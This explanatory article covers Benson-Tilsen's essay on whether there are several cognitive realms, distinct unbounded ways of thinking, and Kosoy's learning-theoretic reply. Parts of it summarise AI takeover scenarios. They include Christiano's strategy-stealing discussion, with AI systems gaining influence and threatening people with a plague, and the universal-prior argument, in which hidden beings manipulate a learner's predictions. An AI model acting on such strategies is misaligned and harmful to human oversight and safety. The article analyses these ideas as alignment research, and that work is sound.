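# Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's question "Are there cognitive realms?"

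## What a cognitive realm is

A cognitive realm is a hypothetical way of thinking that has no limit on what it can come to understand, and that differs in all its parts and at its source from other, equally unlimited ways of thinking. The term comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's essay *Are there cognitive realms?* (2022), which leaves open whether more than one exists. The question matters because people learn to interpret minds by interpreting other people, whose minds all have much the same origin. If there are several realms, that practice may be a poor guide to minds with a different origin.

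Benson-Tilsen studied mathematics and in June 2017 joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley. According to the Foresight Institute's profile of him, he worked there on the foundations of rational agency, including how an agent could make decisions it would still endorse after examining itself. He has since left the field and, according to his Manifund profile, now works on human intelligence enhancement. He finished the essay for his blog on 16 November 2022 and cross-posted it to the forum LessWrong on 12 March 2023. He describes it as "more like research notes than exposition" and warns that he has no clear examples to build on because he doesn't know whether realms exist.

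### The definition

His question is: "Are there unbounded modes of thinking that are systemically, radically distinct from each other?" Three of those words need unpacking.

A mode of thinking is *unbounded* if there is no limit on how much it can understand, which domains it can master, or which possible goals it can achieve. This concerns potential, so ignorance of chemistry is not a bound for someone who can learn it. A pocket calculator can never learn chemistry, so it is bounded, as is any other tool or animal with a limited repertoire. Failing at an impossible goal, such as trisecting every angle with ruler and compass, doesn't make a mode bounded. Presumably only the mode has to be unlimited, not each thinker who uses it, because any actual thinker runs out of time and memory.

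*Systemically* means that the difference has to involve all the elements of the thinking as they adapt to one another and provide one another's context. A person with a prodigious memory or a bat's sonar would not qualify, because that would be one unusual part in an otherwise ordinary mind. If the difference were systemic, memory would work differently partly because inference did, and inference partly because language did.

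Benson-Tilsen uses *radically* to mean "at the root", following its Latin origin, rather than "extremely". Someone who believes the earth is flat holds an extreme opinion, but shares the same background of perception, language and everyday inference as a geographer. A radical difference includes that background, as well as whatever keeps generating the thinking and will shape it in new domains. This excludes any difference that would disappear as two minds learned more. *An important thing that the AGI alignment field never understood* makes a similar distinction with the term "deep change", which means change to elements of a mind that one would have considered core, as opposed to another piece of data for existing hypotheses.

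Two realms therefore cannot differ in what their thinkers could eventually understand. If thinkers in realm A could eventually understand some theorem and thinkers in realm B never could, B would have a bound and so would not be a realm. Realms can differ in how a mind arrives at the theorem, what else it connects the theorem to, how easily a mind from elsewhere could recognise the result, and how long the work takes. B might need a thousand years for what A does in a morning and still be unbounded. It is a separate question whether some kinds of mind are permanently shut off from some truths, which philosophers discuss as cognitive closure.

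Benson-Tilsen also wants realms to be objective. A realm is a kind of place, and several quite different minds could be in the same one. This fits a common picture among AI theorists called mindspace, in which every possible mind is a point and similar minds lie close together. A realm would then be a region or cluster in mindspace. He also offers other names, including "cognitive style", "state of mind" and "species of thinking". These have different implications for whether a mind could change realms, since a person's state of mind can change but an animal's species can't. He does not choose between the names, and later asks whether one mind could be in more than one realm.

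### Realms, domains and micro-realms

A cognitive realm is a way for a mind to deal with domains, which are types of task or environment, such as chess or plumbing. Domains can be very abstract, and Benson-Tilsen counts causal reasoning and even reprogramming oneself among them. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Benson-Tilsen's former institute, used the same term when he defined intelligence as efficient optimization across domains.

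Cognitive realms and domains need not correspond one to one. A mind might do better in one realm for some domains and in another for others, and a single domain might suit several realms. This is consistent with the definition, under which a mind can master any domain in any realm, if "suits" means something like ease or effort. A mind could then prefer one realm because it makes a domain easier to handle, just as most people can do long division in Roman numerals if they must but find it easier in Arabic numerals.

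Mathematics is an example of what he calls a micro-realm, which is like a realm but bounded. As a domain, mathematics consists of numbers, shapes, proofs and so on. As a micro-realm, it also includes the mathematician's stock mental operations, such as trying a small case or looking for an invariant, and the ways a mind gradually remakes itself to be good at the subject. Mathematics is bounded in this sense even though it may be inexhaustible. The habits of proof do not by themselves tell anyone how to comfort a friend, and translating an outside problem into mathematics takes another kind of thinking.

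If micro-realms are real, ordinary thinking might consist largely of carrying a question into one micro-realm, working on it there, and carrying the answer to the next. Benson-Tilsen compares this with the Nelson–Oppen method in automated reasoning, which splits a mixed problem, such as one involving both arithmetic and operations on lists, among specialist solvers that share the equalities they deduce. The comparison is loose, and he doubts whether "micro-realm" refers to anything real, but the comparison does help define a realm. Just as no single solver can handle the mixed problem, no micro-realm is a whole way of thinking, so a realm would have to include the exchange between micro-realms.

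### Testing the candidates

The essay lists nine possible examples, some in only a line or two, without checking them against the definition. The examples that are plausibly unbounded tend to differ too little to qualify, and it is hard to argue that the fundamentally different ones are unbounded.

Two minds with different ontologies, meaning different sets of concepts for dividing up the world, are not necessarily in different cognitive realms. If both are anything like human minds, they have as good a claim as any to be unbounded, but they would also have to differ at the root, in how they acquire new concepts. A difference in vocabulary is weak evidence of that. People learn second languages and coin words for things their grandparents had no name for, which suggests that a common ability to make concepts underlies the concepts themselves.

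Different epistemologies are different rules for what to believe. The essay's example is a mind that acts as though whatever some authority tells it is true. A Bayesian, who starts with probabilities and revises them as evidence comes in, would behave that way only if it started with the very odd near-certainty that the authority is right and that it has understood the authority correctly. This is a real difference in how the belief forms, but once the authority has spoken, the believer may plan and act just like a Bayesian who happened to believe the same sentence. The believer's understanding also seems to stop where the authority's does. If the authority keeps learning without limit, the authority does the unbounded thinking, and the believer mainly interprets and obeys.

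Value systems do better on unboundedness. Benson-Tilsen starts with familiar moral theories that judge an act by its consequences, by duty or by the character it expresses. He adds five theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would bring about, and evidential decision theory ranks them by what they would be evidence of. Three newer theories (timeless, updateless and functional) treat a choice roughly as the output of a procedure that others may be predicting or running too. None of these theories obviously limits what an agent could learn. But a causal and an evidential decision theorist can agree on all of physics, make the same choices in most of daily life and differ only on a few unusual problems, so a decision theory looks like one component of a system rather than a whole one.

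Some of the odder agents later in the same entry are more promising. One has a fixed goal, stated in a fixed set of concepts, and relates everything it invents to that goal. Another is a coalition of knowledge-bearers that keeps expanding. The fixed-goal agent would have to keep translating its discoveries into its original concepts, while the coalition might have no central goal or set of concepts to translate into. This difference could plausibly affect every part of the agents' thinking and persist as that thinking grew, and neither agent has an evident limit on its growth. If anything on the list meets all three conditions, it is probably a pair of this kind, though nobody has built either agent to find out. Other agents in the entry look weaker, such as one that copies other agents' behaviour or plays stock roles, which can perhaps go no further than the agents or roles it imitates.

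A mind that has no values, "just understands stuff" and takes no meaningful actions does not meet the definition of "unbounded" as worded, because being unbounded includes being able to achieve possible goals and this mind pursues none. Benson-Tilsen is unsure that the idea of such a mind makes sense. Even pure understanding seems to require choosing what to think about next, and a lasting preference for some questions over others is already something like a value.

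He takes his example of thinking without concepts from the preface to Michel Foucault's *The Order of Things*, which describes people with aphasia, a language disorder, trying to sort skeins of coloured wool. The patient puts the lightest skeins in one corner, the red ones in another, and the softest and the longest in two other places, then breaks up the groups and starts again. This difference is about as deep as any on the list, because the patient has lost the stable grid in which things count as alike or unlike. It is also the clearest failure on reach, because the patient never finishes sorting the wool. Foucault's passage gives some idea of what thinking without fixed concepts might be like, but no reason to suppose that it could achieve anything.

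When thinking exists only within a group, a different difficulty is deciding whether the mind is the group or the single participant. Two people in a deep conversation can work out something new that neither would recover alone, because each is in a different state of mind without the other. The same can happen among teammates in constant communication. Groups of people have built up the sciences, so if any human thinking is unbounded, theirs is. But the members still use ordinary human minds and language, so a group counted as one mind may think much as each member does, only with more people. If the mind is instead the single participant, the example describes a fragment, which the definition does not cover.

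### The hard cases: evolution and MuZero

Biological evolution appears in the list three times. A species mostly doesn't share knowledge within itself, so to the extent that evolution thinks, it thinks less in a language than people do. Evolution also seems to design things without holding beliefs. A stretch of genome may correspond to some feature of the environment, but the nearest the stretch comes to a proposition is "this code-fragment is useful in this context". Evolution's outer procedure is always to make gene variants more or less common according to how well they get copied, including through relatives. Benson-Tilsen calls this "a single note of optimization", with the reservations that mate choice shades into something richer and that the structure of the genome may do some of what concepts do for people.

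Evolution, then, differs from human thought about as radically as anything could, if it counts as thinking. Benson-Tilsen allows that "thinking" may be the wrong word, but points out that evolution rearranges things towards suitability, powerfully enough to matter. Whether evolution is unbounded depends on whether the work of the organisms it produces counts as its own. Natural selection has never proved a theorem by itself, but it did produce primates that prove them. If their work counts as evolution's, then evolution's reach is at least as great as theirs, but the thinking that proves the theorems is still human thinking, so this doesn't give a second realm. If their work doesn't count, evolution looks bounded, because it serves no goal except the spread of genes and can only reach designs whose intermediate stages survive. A defender could reply that selection might go on refining organisms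 for ever without producing anything like a brain. That would be a second unbounded process, but unbounded in what it can build, whereas the definition also requires understanding.

MuZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess, Go, shogi and a set of Atari video games without being given the rules. It learns a model that predicts how a game will go, searches through possible moves in that model, picks one, and uses the results to improve the model. Training improves the predictions but never changes this cycle, and Benson-Tilsen concludes that "it's just a search, it doesn't think in another way". As built, MuZero is bounded, because someone has to supply the set of possible moves and the score, and it cannot look for a domain that nobody has set up for it. If the learned model in a vastly larger version came to contain something like general thought, the program's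 realm would depend on that thought rather than on the search around it.

A fixed outer procedure therefore cannot settle the matter by itself. Neurons presumably obey fixed rules too, at least at the level of chemistry, and few people conclude from this that human thought is all of one kind. The relevant difference may be how much the fixed procedure constrains what happens inside it. MuZero's search determines the form of every decision the program makes, while the chemistry of neurons leaves people free to invent algebra or change their methods. But this is a difference of degree, and it exposes a gap in the definition. "Radical" means "to the root", and Benson-Tilsen does not say which level of a thinking system is the root. If it is the outermost procedure, evolution and human beings differ radically, and so, perhaps, do many pairs of computer programs. If it is wherever new ideas come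 from, two systems with quite different underlying machinery could still belong to the same realm.

### Where one realm stops

Even with the root located, counting realms could be impossible. Benson-Tilsen expects the same trouble that linguists have with languages and biologists with species. In a dialect continuum, people in neighbouring villages understand each other but people at opposite ends of the region do not, and no clear border separates one language from the next. In a ring species, neighbouring populations around a barrier interbreed, but the populations where the ends of the chain meet do not. Minds could be similar. Mind A might find B readable, B might find C readable, and so on to Z, whose thoughts are opaque to A. Being in the same realm would then not be transitive, and there would be no right number of realms, although the gulf between A and Z would be real.

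So he replaces the yes-or-no question with several narrower ones. He asks how different minds can be, how near the core the differences can go, and how uninterpretable one mind can be to another. The answers are matters of degree and don't require borders between realms. He also asks whether mindspace has well-separated clusters with basins of attraction, so that a mind that starts near a cluster tends to drift into it as it develops. If it does, the chain from A to Z has gaps, and it makes sense again to talk of distinct realms.

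Some of Benson-Tilsen's questions concern competition. In some contexts, a mind may have to specialise at a fundamental level to keep up with its rivals. Or minds may converge as they grow more capable, since any mind can simulate some version of any other, perhaps a weaker one, and may be able to copy whatever works. But a borrowed strategy might run alongside the borrower's own thinking without becoming part of it, so two minds could perform alike and still think differently. He also asks whether being able to carry out a "pivotal act", alignment researchers' term for an action that decisively changes the world's prospects, implies anything about the realm a mind is in.

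His last and most practical question is whether a method for interpreting minds or keeping them safe could work in some realms and fail in others, and whether success at interpretation could depend on which realm the interpreter is in.

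## Arguments that realms exist, and that they do not

Benson-Tilsen gives six reasons why there might be several realms and five why there might not. Most are a few sentences long and rest on analogies with things like genes, computer code and card games. Several of the reasons against are replies to particular reasons in favour. The definition of a realm excludes differences that disappear with learning, so it also matters how long each supposed difference would last. For example, two students who learned arithmetic by different methods may think differently at age ten but no longer do so at forty.

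### Bottlenecks and abstraction

Every mind has bottlenecks, where it has to work with a limited amount of something. Its probabilities have to add up to one, so to believe more strongly in one possible world it has to believe less in others. It has limited computing power, so it must decide what to think about. It has a finite number of actuators, such as hands or motors, so it can do only a limited number of things at once. If it wants others to coordinate with it, it has to settle on a way of deciding that they can understand and that actually determines its actions.

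Ideas that many other ideas depend on create another bottleneck. Revising such an idea changes the context of everything connected to it, but a mind can instead keep the old idea and make a second version for the new purpose. Genes can change in the same two ways. A mutation in a gene that influences several traits may be good for one and bad for another, or the gene may be duplicated and the copy can evolve a new function.

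Benson-Tilsen calls the second version a Doppelgänger. In *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem* (2022), he describes it as a concept that serves some of the same functions as another but remains distinct from it in the mind. In one of his examples, a person with a brain lesion claims to be blind but reaches straight for the handle of a coffee cup. This person has one understanding of the cup for talking and another for grasping, and the two barely connect.

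Benson-Tilsen infers from this that a mind has to keep to a fairly small part of mindspace, and so perhaps has to belong to a single realm. This inference is the weakest step, because scarcity can force a choice even when the options don't form distinct groups. For example, a shopper with a fixed budget has to choose what to buy, but shopping baskets don't fall into a few distinct kinds.

Most of these limits also apply only at a given moment, and a mind can do different things at different times. Differences in probability are especially unlikely to last, because two minds that start with different probabilities will usually move closer as they see the same evidence, as long as neither ruled out the truth at the outset. The need to be legible to others might last longer, because partners rely on a mind to keep deciding in the same way, but the mind may still be free to change how it understands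 things.

Benson-Tilsen himself replies that abstraction can remove some bottlenecks. Nobody can think separately about every smooth, finite surface, but a mathematician can think about all of them at once with the concept "smooth compact Riemannian 2-manifold". The concept covers spheres, eggs, doughnuts and endless other shapes, and a theorem about it holds for each. So a mind may not have a fixed stock of attention to divide among its interests.

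This reply works well for attention but poorly for action, because a general theorem doesn't let anyone do more things at once, and applying it to a particular doughnut still takes some calculation. Another reply is that a mind can keep doppelgängers, two versions of the same idea, instead of choosing between them, but it may then fail to use one to check the other. Benson-Tilsen imagines a mind that can picture how to undo a stretch or rotation of the plane and has also written a program that does the equivalent calculation. If it hasn't connected the two, it might accept an answer from the program that the picture would show to be absurd.

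### Parts that favour their own kind

A better reason to expect distinct kinds of mind is that the parts of a mind affect which other parts will be useful. Benson-Tilsen explains this with computer code. A function that sorts a list of names can either return a sorted copy or rearrange the original, which programmers call mutating its argument. Either method works, but once the rest of a program relies on lists staying unchanged, a function that rearranges one will cause errors elsewhere, perhaps in a part that needed the names in order of arrival. The more code follows the rule of leaving lists unchanged, the more trouble it is to break that rule, so the next programmer follows it too.

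Benson-Tilsen thinks minds may develop in the same way as species. Just as the best variant of a gene depends partly on the other genes that accompany it, the best idea for a mental task depends partly on the ideas already there. Early habits would favour later habits that suit them. He calls this "autogenous", or self-generated, specialisation, and suggests that it could keep reinforcing itself until minds were as distinct as species.

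His other example is the Semitic languages. In Hebrew, most roots have three consonants, and speakers form words by fitting a root into a pattern of vowels and other sounds. The root k-t-v, for writing, gives *katav* ("he wrote") and *mikhtav* ("letter"). Benson-Tilsen suggests that this unusual way of building words sustains itself. The patterns are built for three consonants because so many roots have three, and people coin new roots with three to fit the patterns. He offers this as a possible explanation, without historical evidence. Modern Hebrew also has some four-consonant verbs, such as *tilfen* ("he telephoned"), so the pressure toward three is strong but not absolute.

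Both examples show how a system can become consistent throughout and stay that way, as "systemic" requires, but they don't show a difference at the root. Any healthy child can learn Hebrew, and any competent programmer can follow either convention. Programmers can also put an adapter between the two styles, by copying a list before passing it to a function that will rearrange it, or they can rewrite the whole program. In *Endo-, Dia-, Para-, and Ecto-systemic novelty* (2023), Benson-Tilsen uses rewriting a program in a different style as an example of change throughout a system, and says moving between cognitive realms would be an extreme change of this kind. Self-reinforcement therefore explains why minds might diverge, but they would stay different only if such a rewrite were too hard or not worth the effort.

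Self-reinforcement alone also doesn't explain why there would be gaps between kinds of mind. To explain the gaps, Benson-Tilsen uses activator-inhibitor systems, in which one process amplifies small differences and another limits them. He gives the example of waves on water. Wind pushes a slightly raised patch higher, so it catches more wind, while the lowered patch beside it catches less. At the same time, the raised water falls back into the trough. Together, these processes turn a nearly flat surface into separate crests.

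In a mind, specialisation would be the activator and the bottlenecks would be the inhibitor. Suppose slightly more than half of a mind's habits belong to style A and the rest to style B. New habits of style A fit in better, so the mind acquires more of them. Because the mind has limited time and computing power, they crowd out habits of style B, and further habits of style A then fit even better. The mind ends up almost entirely A, while another that started with slightly more B ends up almost entirely B. This also explains why the options would fall into groups, which the argument from bottlenecks did not explain on its own.

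But the mechanism gives each mind a definite style without making different minds share one. A thousand minds might specialise in a thousand ways, leaving mindspace with isolated points and no regions. Regions could form through local convergence, in which the features that define a cluster create a need for other features, so that every mind in the cluster acquires those too. Benson-Tilsen compares this to animals that specialise in moving fast through water, which evolve smooth skin whatever their ancestry.

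Both sides can use the example of swimming animals. A dolphin has smooth skin and a streamlined body like many fish, but it still breathes air and suckles its young. Minds that converge on the same useful features could likewise keep differences that come from their separate origins. But if a need common to one cluster makes its members alike, a need common to all minds should make all of them alike, at least in some respects.

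### Structures and limits common to all minds

Two of the reasons against realms rely on needs of this general sort. The first is the "absoluteness of structure", the idea that many or all structures take the same form in any mind that understands them well enough. As Benson-Tilsen puts it, "the cosmos might consist of Things".

The capital letter marks an idea he sets out in *The thingness of things* (2022). He proposes that a thing is an "inductive nexus of reference". In his broad sense, X refers to Y if minds that think about X soon think about Y. A nexus is a dense cluster of such connections, and it is inductive if the connections a mind has already noticed are a reliable sign that there are more to find. For example, people first notice that dogs, mice and lions are warm, furry and four-limbed, then look further and find that each has a spine and a spleen. The number seven is also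 a thing, and people can reach it by counting apples, listing primes or writing 111 in binary. If the world consists of things like this, minds that start from very different places might end up with much the same understanding.

Mathematics provides some support for the view that there are not several realms. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing gave very different-looking definitions of what a step-by-step procedure can compute, and the two turned out to cover exactly the same functions. But the support is limited, because working with Church's nested functions feels nothing like working with Turing's tape and symbols. Realms by definition have the same reach, so there could still be several even if they all agree on what is computable.

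Benson-Tilsen's account of things is also circular. He defines them by what minds think of next, admits that he doesn't like how subjective this makes them, and so refers to where "minds in general" are led. But this assumes that minds in general are led the same way, which is much of what is in question when we ask whether realms exist. One commenter on the essay about things argues that abstractions depend on how the minds that create them are organised, and that none exists independently of minds. The commenter allows that the universe might constrain all minds to form similar abstractions, but doesn't think anyone knows enough to prove it. Another commenter asks how minds could extract information from an environment that had no structure. That seems a fair challenge to the idea that minds invent everything, though there could still be more than one good way to divide up a structured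 world.

The "absoluteness of constraints" is better supported. Information theory and computational complexity set limits that apply to any mind. To find out which of eight equally likely things is true, a mind needs three yes-or-no answers on average, whatever it is made of. Likewise, any method of sorting by comparison needs some minimum number of comparisons in the worst case. All minds will therefore have, as Benson-Tilsen puts it, "some pressures in common affecting their shape".

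However, systems that face the same limit can have different designs. Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half and merges them. Heapsort arranges the items in a tree with the largest at the top and repeatedly removes the top item. Both come within a modest factor of the theoretical minimum, but they work quite differently. The LessWrong post *We are confused about agency* makes a similar comparison with biology. Thermodynamics limits every living thing and most of them carry their genes in DNA, but they use a wide array of mechanisms, and the post argues that the same is true of agency.

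Of these two arguments, only the one from structure would make realms temporary. If it is correct, minds can differ for a long time while their understanding is shallow, but will grow alike as their understanding deepens. The argument from constraints implies that some parts of minds will always be similar, and leaves open whether the other parts will be.

Benson-Tilsen seems to hold a view between the two. In a February 2026 comment on *We are confused about agency*, he writes that a mind converges over time on certain core elements. Some of these, such as Bayesian reasoning, are general to minds. Others are specific to a mind, its values or its cognitive realm, and a mind converges on them "by choice (choice of what to be)". He believes, for instance, that he could decide never to torture anyone pointlessly and keep to that through any amount of self-improvement. If so, a mind might be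 able to abandon its realm and never want to. But his example is a single value, which two otherwise similar minds could hold or lack, so it doesn't show that anyone could choose and keep a whole way of thinking.

### Mixing two good designs

If minds in different realms had different strengths, an ambitious mind would have reason to try to combine them. Benson-Tilsen argues from the "non-convexity of synergy" that doing so might make the mind worse. A set of designs is convex if any blend of two members is also a member, and he doubts that the set of good minds is convex. In the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, players build decks around cards that are much more powerful together than apart. A deck made from half of one excellent deck and half of another in a very different style would probably lose to both.

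To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a mind has four parts, each of which can be of style A or style B, and it scores one point for every pair of parts that match. Four parts make six pairs, so a mind that is all A or all B scores 6. A half-and-half mind has one matching pair of As and one of Bs, so it scores 2. If a mind changes from A to B one part at a time, its score goes from 6 to 3, then 2, then 3, and back to 6.

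Now suppose B is the better style and each matching pair of Bs is worth two points. The scores on the way from A to B become 6, 3, 3, 6 and 12. A mind that accepts only immediate improvements will never make the first change, even though it could double its score by switching completely to B. Evolution is often in this position, because it can't plan for the benefit of later generations. A mind can avoid this if it can see the whole route, or build the new version separately and then switch to it. So synergy can keep two minds apart while they improve gradually, but may stop doing so once they can redesign themselves.

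A mind might also keep both designs whole. The mixed deck is weak partly because players draw cards at random, so they often hold half of one combination and half of another. A mind has more control over which of its parts it uses. People already do something like this with physics. Benson-Tilsen points out that most people who learn quantum mechanics keep it alongside relativity, Newtonian mechanics and an everyday sense of how objects behave. The ideas within each of these are closely connected to one another and more loosely connected to the others, and each has its own uses. He calls such additions *parasystemic*, meaning they exist alongside the rest of the system.

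Benson-Tilsen's last reason in favour, "non-integrability", is that it "might not always be feasible" to integrate different kinds of cognition into one mind. The opposite reason, "integrability", is that perhaps a unified mind can understand anything worth understanding, to which he adds "IDK". He barely argues for either. Any answer depends on what counts as unified. A collection of specialised services that pass work to one another, such as Eric Drexler has proposed for AI, could use several kinds of cognition, but Benson-Tilsen notes that it would lack the tight integration of an agent with central decision-making. He also asks whether one can "think in two languages at the same time", but doesn't answer.

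The most important disagreement is probably over whether some ways of thinking cannot be combined. The other arguments for realms explain how minds might come to differ, or why they would find it hard to change, but enough skill at self-redesign might overcome that difficulty. If two ways of thinking cannot be combined, growth alone won't remove the difference, because a mind would have to give up one to acquire the other. Even then, separate realms would last only if minds didn't all switch to the same way of thinking.

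### Strategy-stealing

The remaining argument against realms is that a mind that can copy what works may not need to combine anything with its own thinking. The term for this, "strategy-stealing", comes from game theory. In some symmetric games where an extra move never hurts, the second player can't have a strategy that guarantees a win, because the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy.

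In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2019) adapted the idea to a contest between people and AI. Suppose that AI systems with their own goals control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99. If people split into 99 groups, each as good at gaining influence as the AI, then by symmetry people should end up with 99 per cent of the influence. Christiano credits this argument to Jessica Taylor. The argument requires that for any strategy the AI could use to shape the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people has an analogous strategy that gains about as much influence. The influence also has to be flexible, so that people can decide later what to use it for.

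This is easiest to believe about resources. If an AI has a good way of making money, an AI working for people can use the same method to make money for them. Other strategies are harder to copy, and Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important, in his view, is that people might learn to build very capable AI without learning to give it their goals. Building such an AI would then be a good strategy only for someone who shared the AI's goals. Human values might also drift from one generation to the next, or institutions might pursue ends of their own.

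Several of Christiano's exceptions to the strategy-stealing assumption come from differences in what the parties need or care about. People need a living planet and an AI may not, so it can threaten them with a plague. If an AI does whatever a certain person wants, an enemy can defeat it by changing that person's mind, and it may be easier to persuade people of some values than others. A minority can threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half, which a majority can't usefully imitate. Reckless agents can take risks that careful ones won't, and agents with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to work together. People also spend much of what they have on the present. Christiano also lists the possibility that many civilisations exist inside simulations, though he sees no obvious way this would break the assumption. He concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is close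 enough to be a useful starting point.

Most of these exceptions would apply even if every mind thought in the same way, so they don't count for or against realms. Wei Dai raises a more relevant objection in the comments on Christiano's post, arguing that people may be unable to understand an AI's more complex or subtle strategies and so be unable to steal them. Christiano answers that people would have an AI to do the stealing for them. It would be trained to imitate, or to satisfy, a still smarter AI, whose judgement of which resources are useful would reflect everything the rival AI knew. This would help if the humans' AI thought in the same way as its rival, or could translate between their ways of thinking, but neither is certain if there are several realms.

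Benson-Tilsen applies the assumption to minds in general. If any mind can do almost as well as any other at any given task, then realms can't make a meaningful difference to performance. The argument depends heavily on how large a gap "almost" allows. A mind that can in principle copy what another does may still be far too slow to match it. A person with pencil and paper could carry out the instructions of any computer program, but at one instruction a second, they would need over thirty years to do what a processor running a billion instructions a second does in one second.

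He also compares strategy-stealing with the argument of *Instrumental goals are almost-equally as tractable as terminal goals*, an article that Eliezer Yudkowsky edited for the website Arbital. An AI that wants resources for making paperclips, rather than to hoard for their own sake, has to make sure its methods don't interfere with making paperclips later. But any competent planner constantly checks that one step won't spoil the next. The best way to lay rails for a cart of titanium hardly depends on whether the titanium will end up in a vault or in paperclips. The article argues that even if the extra checking required 5 per cent more computation, a competent agent could simply do it.

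This is a good reason to think that agents with different goals can use similar means. It is a weaker reason to think that agents with different ways of thinking can do so, because the two AIs in the example might differ only in their goals. Strategy-stealing across realms would require translation between ways of thinking to be easy, and the example doesn't test whether it is.

Even if realms make little difference to who wins a competition, they could still matter a great deal to anyone trying to interpret a mind or keep it safe. Two minds can get the same result in different ways, and a method for interpreting one may not work on the other. Benson-Tilsen describes a mind that moves objects of a certain shape and density along carefully calculated paths, without connecting those calculations with the idea of coffee. An observer who looked inside it for the concept of a coffee cup would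 not find one, even though the mind was handling a coffee cup as well as anyone.

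## Vanessa Kosoy's formal version and other replies

The term "way of thinking" is so vague here that it is hard to tell whether one mind can copy or absorb another's. Vanessa Kosoy, who directs AI research at the Israeli nonprofit ALTER, proposed a more exact version in a comment reviewing the essay. Kosoy seems to have written the comment for LessWrong's review of posts from 2023, probably in the two months before the results came out on 6 February 2025.

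Kosoy starts from learning theory, the branch of computer science concerned with proving what an algorithm can learn from a given amount of data and computing time. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) sets out a programme for basing AI alignment on this theory. Will Petillo writes in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* that the approach is appealing because, although anyone can join a philosophical discussion of what it means to have "goals" or "understanding", the lack of precision makes such questions intractable.

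### Minds as learning algorithms

Kosoy treats a mind as a learning algorithm and sorts learning algorithms by what she calls their semantics and syntax. The semantics covers what kind of object the algorithm learns, what data or feedback it gets, and what counts as success. A spam filter, for example, learns a rule for sorting messages, gets corrections from its user, and succeeds if it makes few mistakes on later messages. A chess program that learns by playing has different semantics. It learns which move to make in each position, gets wins and losses as feedback, and succeeds if it wins often.

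The syntax is the set of hypotheses the algorithm can represent, along with the weights it gives them before it receives any data. One spam filter might choose only among rules that score every word and add up the scores. Another might choose only among chains of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the message mentions a prize and, if so, whether the sender is a stranger. The two filters have the same semantics but different syntaxes.

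Neither filter is unbounded, but the same two terms apply to learners of any size. Benson-Tilsen leaves open which level of a thinking system is its root. In Kosoy's terms, it is the learning algorithm. Benson-Tilsen would probably disagree, because he has argued that the architecture someone writes down for a mind may not describe the mind for long. A programmer could give a Bayesian program a list labelled "hypotheses", but a very capable version might end up doing its real reasoning elsewhere in memory. The original syntax would then describe only how the program started out.

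### Different semantics

Kosoy is most interested in semantics that are in some sense agentic, such as reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect reward. Different agentic semantics could be different cognitive realms if they lasted, but she thinks it plausible that most of them are reflectively unstable, meaning that a mind able to examine and redesign itself wouldn't keep them.

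A standard puzzle in decision theory shows how this can happen. A driver who is an excellent judge of character finds a traveller stranded in the desert, and will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him $100 when they arrive. The traveller is a causal decision theorist. Once she is in town, paying would bring about nothing she wants, so she wouldn't pay. The driver can tell, so he leaves her there. If she could have changed how she makes decisions before she met him, she would have made herself someone who pays.

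But instability alone doesn't make everyone converge. The traveller has a reason to change how she deals with people who will judge her in future, but not how she responds to judgements people made before she rewrote herself, since the rewrite can't affect those. Her new decision theory might therefore keep traces of the old one. Differences in semantics would disappear only if all the unstable kinds led to the same stable kind.

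Kosoy's candidate for that kind is infra-Bayesian physicalism. An ordinary Bayesian gives every possibility an exact probability, but an infra-Bayesian can leave some probabilities open, and it picks the action with the best worst case. If it knows only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 60 per cent, and rain would spoil its plans, it plans for 60. Kosoy published the physicalist part in November 2021. A typical reinforcement learner has hypotheses about how its observations depend on its actions, as if it stood outside the world, while a physicalist agent has hypotheses about the whole universe and the computations that take place in it, including its own. It can also care about computations far away from it.

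She suggests in one sentence how other agents might be driven to this position, referring to an argument by Paul Christiano about a learner that considers every possible program as an explanation of its observations and favours short ones. Some short programs describe entire universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in a few of them. Those beings could guess that such learners exist elsewhere and supply accurate predictions until a false one would serve their purposes. The learner would then rely on predictions that those beings controlled.

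Kosoy doesn't explain how this leads to physicalism. Presumably she means that beings capable of such a plan already think about universes from the outside, so a learner with other semantics would end up acting on behalf of physicalists. This is a long chain of speculation, and she claims only that it "might be a mechanism". Reflective instability also normally means that a learner examines its own semantics and finds them inadequate. Here the learner would be taken over, and its semantics would stop mattering without its ever having done so.

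### Different syntaxes

The other candidate is a difference in syntax. Kosoy asks whether there is a "universal" syntax, one that lets a mind learn efficiently and into which every other efficiently learnable syntax can be translated efficiently. She calls this "a wide open question".

An example, which isn't hers, shows why efficiency matters. Suppose a learner has to tell whether a string of 30 bits contains an odd number of ones (its parity). One syntax consists of linear rules over the values 0 and 1. Each rule gives every bit a coefficient of 0 or 1, and the learner adds up the bits with coefficient 1, counting 1 + 1 as 0. The correct rule gives every bit a coefficient of 1 and takes 30 coefficients to write down.

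Another syntax consists of decision trees, which check one bit at a time and branch on its value. Changing any single bit changes the parity, so the tree must check all 30 bits before it can stop. It therefore needs a separate leaf for each of the 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible strings, whereas the first syntax can express the same rule compactly.

The first learner can treat each example as an equation and solve for the coefficients, and 40 random strings with correct answers are almost always enough. The second would normally start by looking for the bit that best predicts the answer, but no single bit helps, because even knowing 29 of the bits leaves the odds exactly even.

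Trees do better on other rules. A tree with three leaves can express the rule "the first two bits are both 1", which no linear rule of this kind can express. So neither syntax is universal. A learner could run both methods side by side and trust whichever predicts better, using about as much computation as running each separately. It would still miss rules that need both at once, such as a tree that tests at every branch whether some group of bits has odd parity. This is a small, checkable example of the difference between keeping two designs whole and integrating them.

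A syntax made up of all computer programs would cover every rule that a computer can follow, but it would be hard to learn with. The obvious method is to try programs from the shortest upwards, and if the right one is 100 bits long, there are roughly 10³⁰ candidates to try. In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy says that a realistic measure of complexity has to take computing resources into account and should be based on what she calls the "frugal universal prior". Such a prior would need to cover what other minds can learn while requiring little enough computation to be usable.

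If a universal syntax exists, a mind that has it can adopt any other mind's hypotheses with reasonable effort, so syntax gives no lasting basis for separate realms. If none exists, every mind will find some things very hard that another mind finds easy. Benson-Tilsen's definition allows for such differences.

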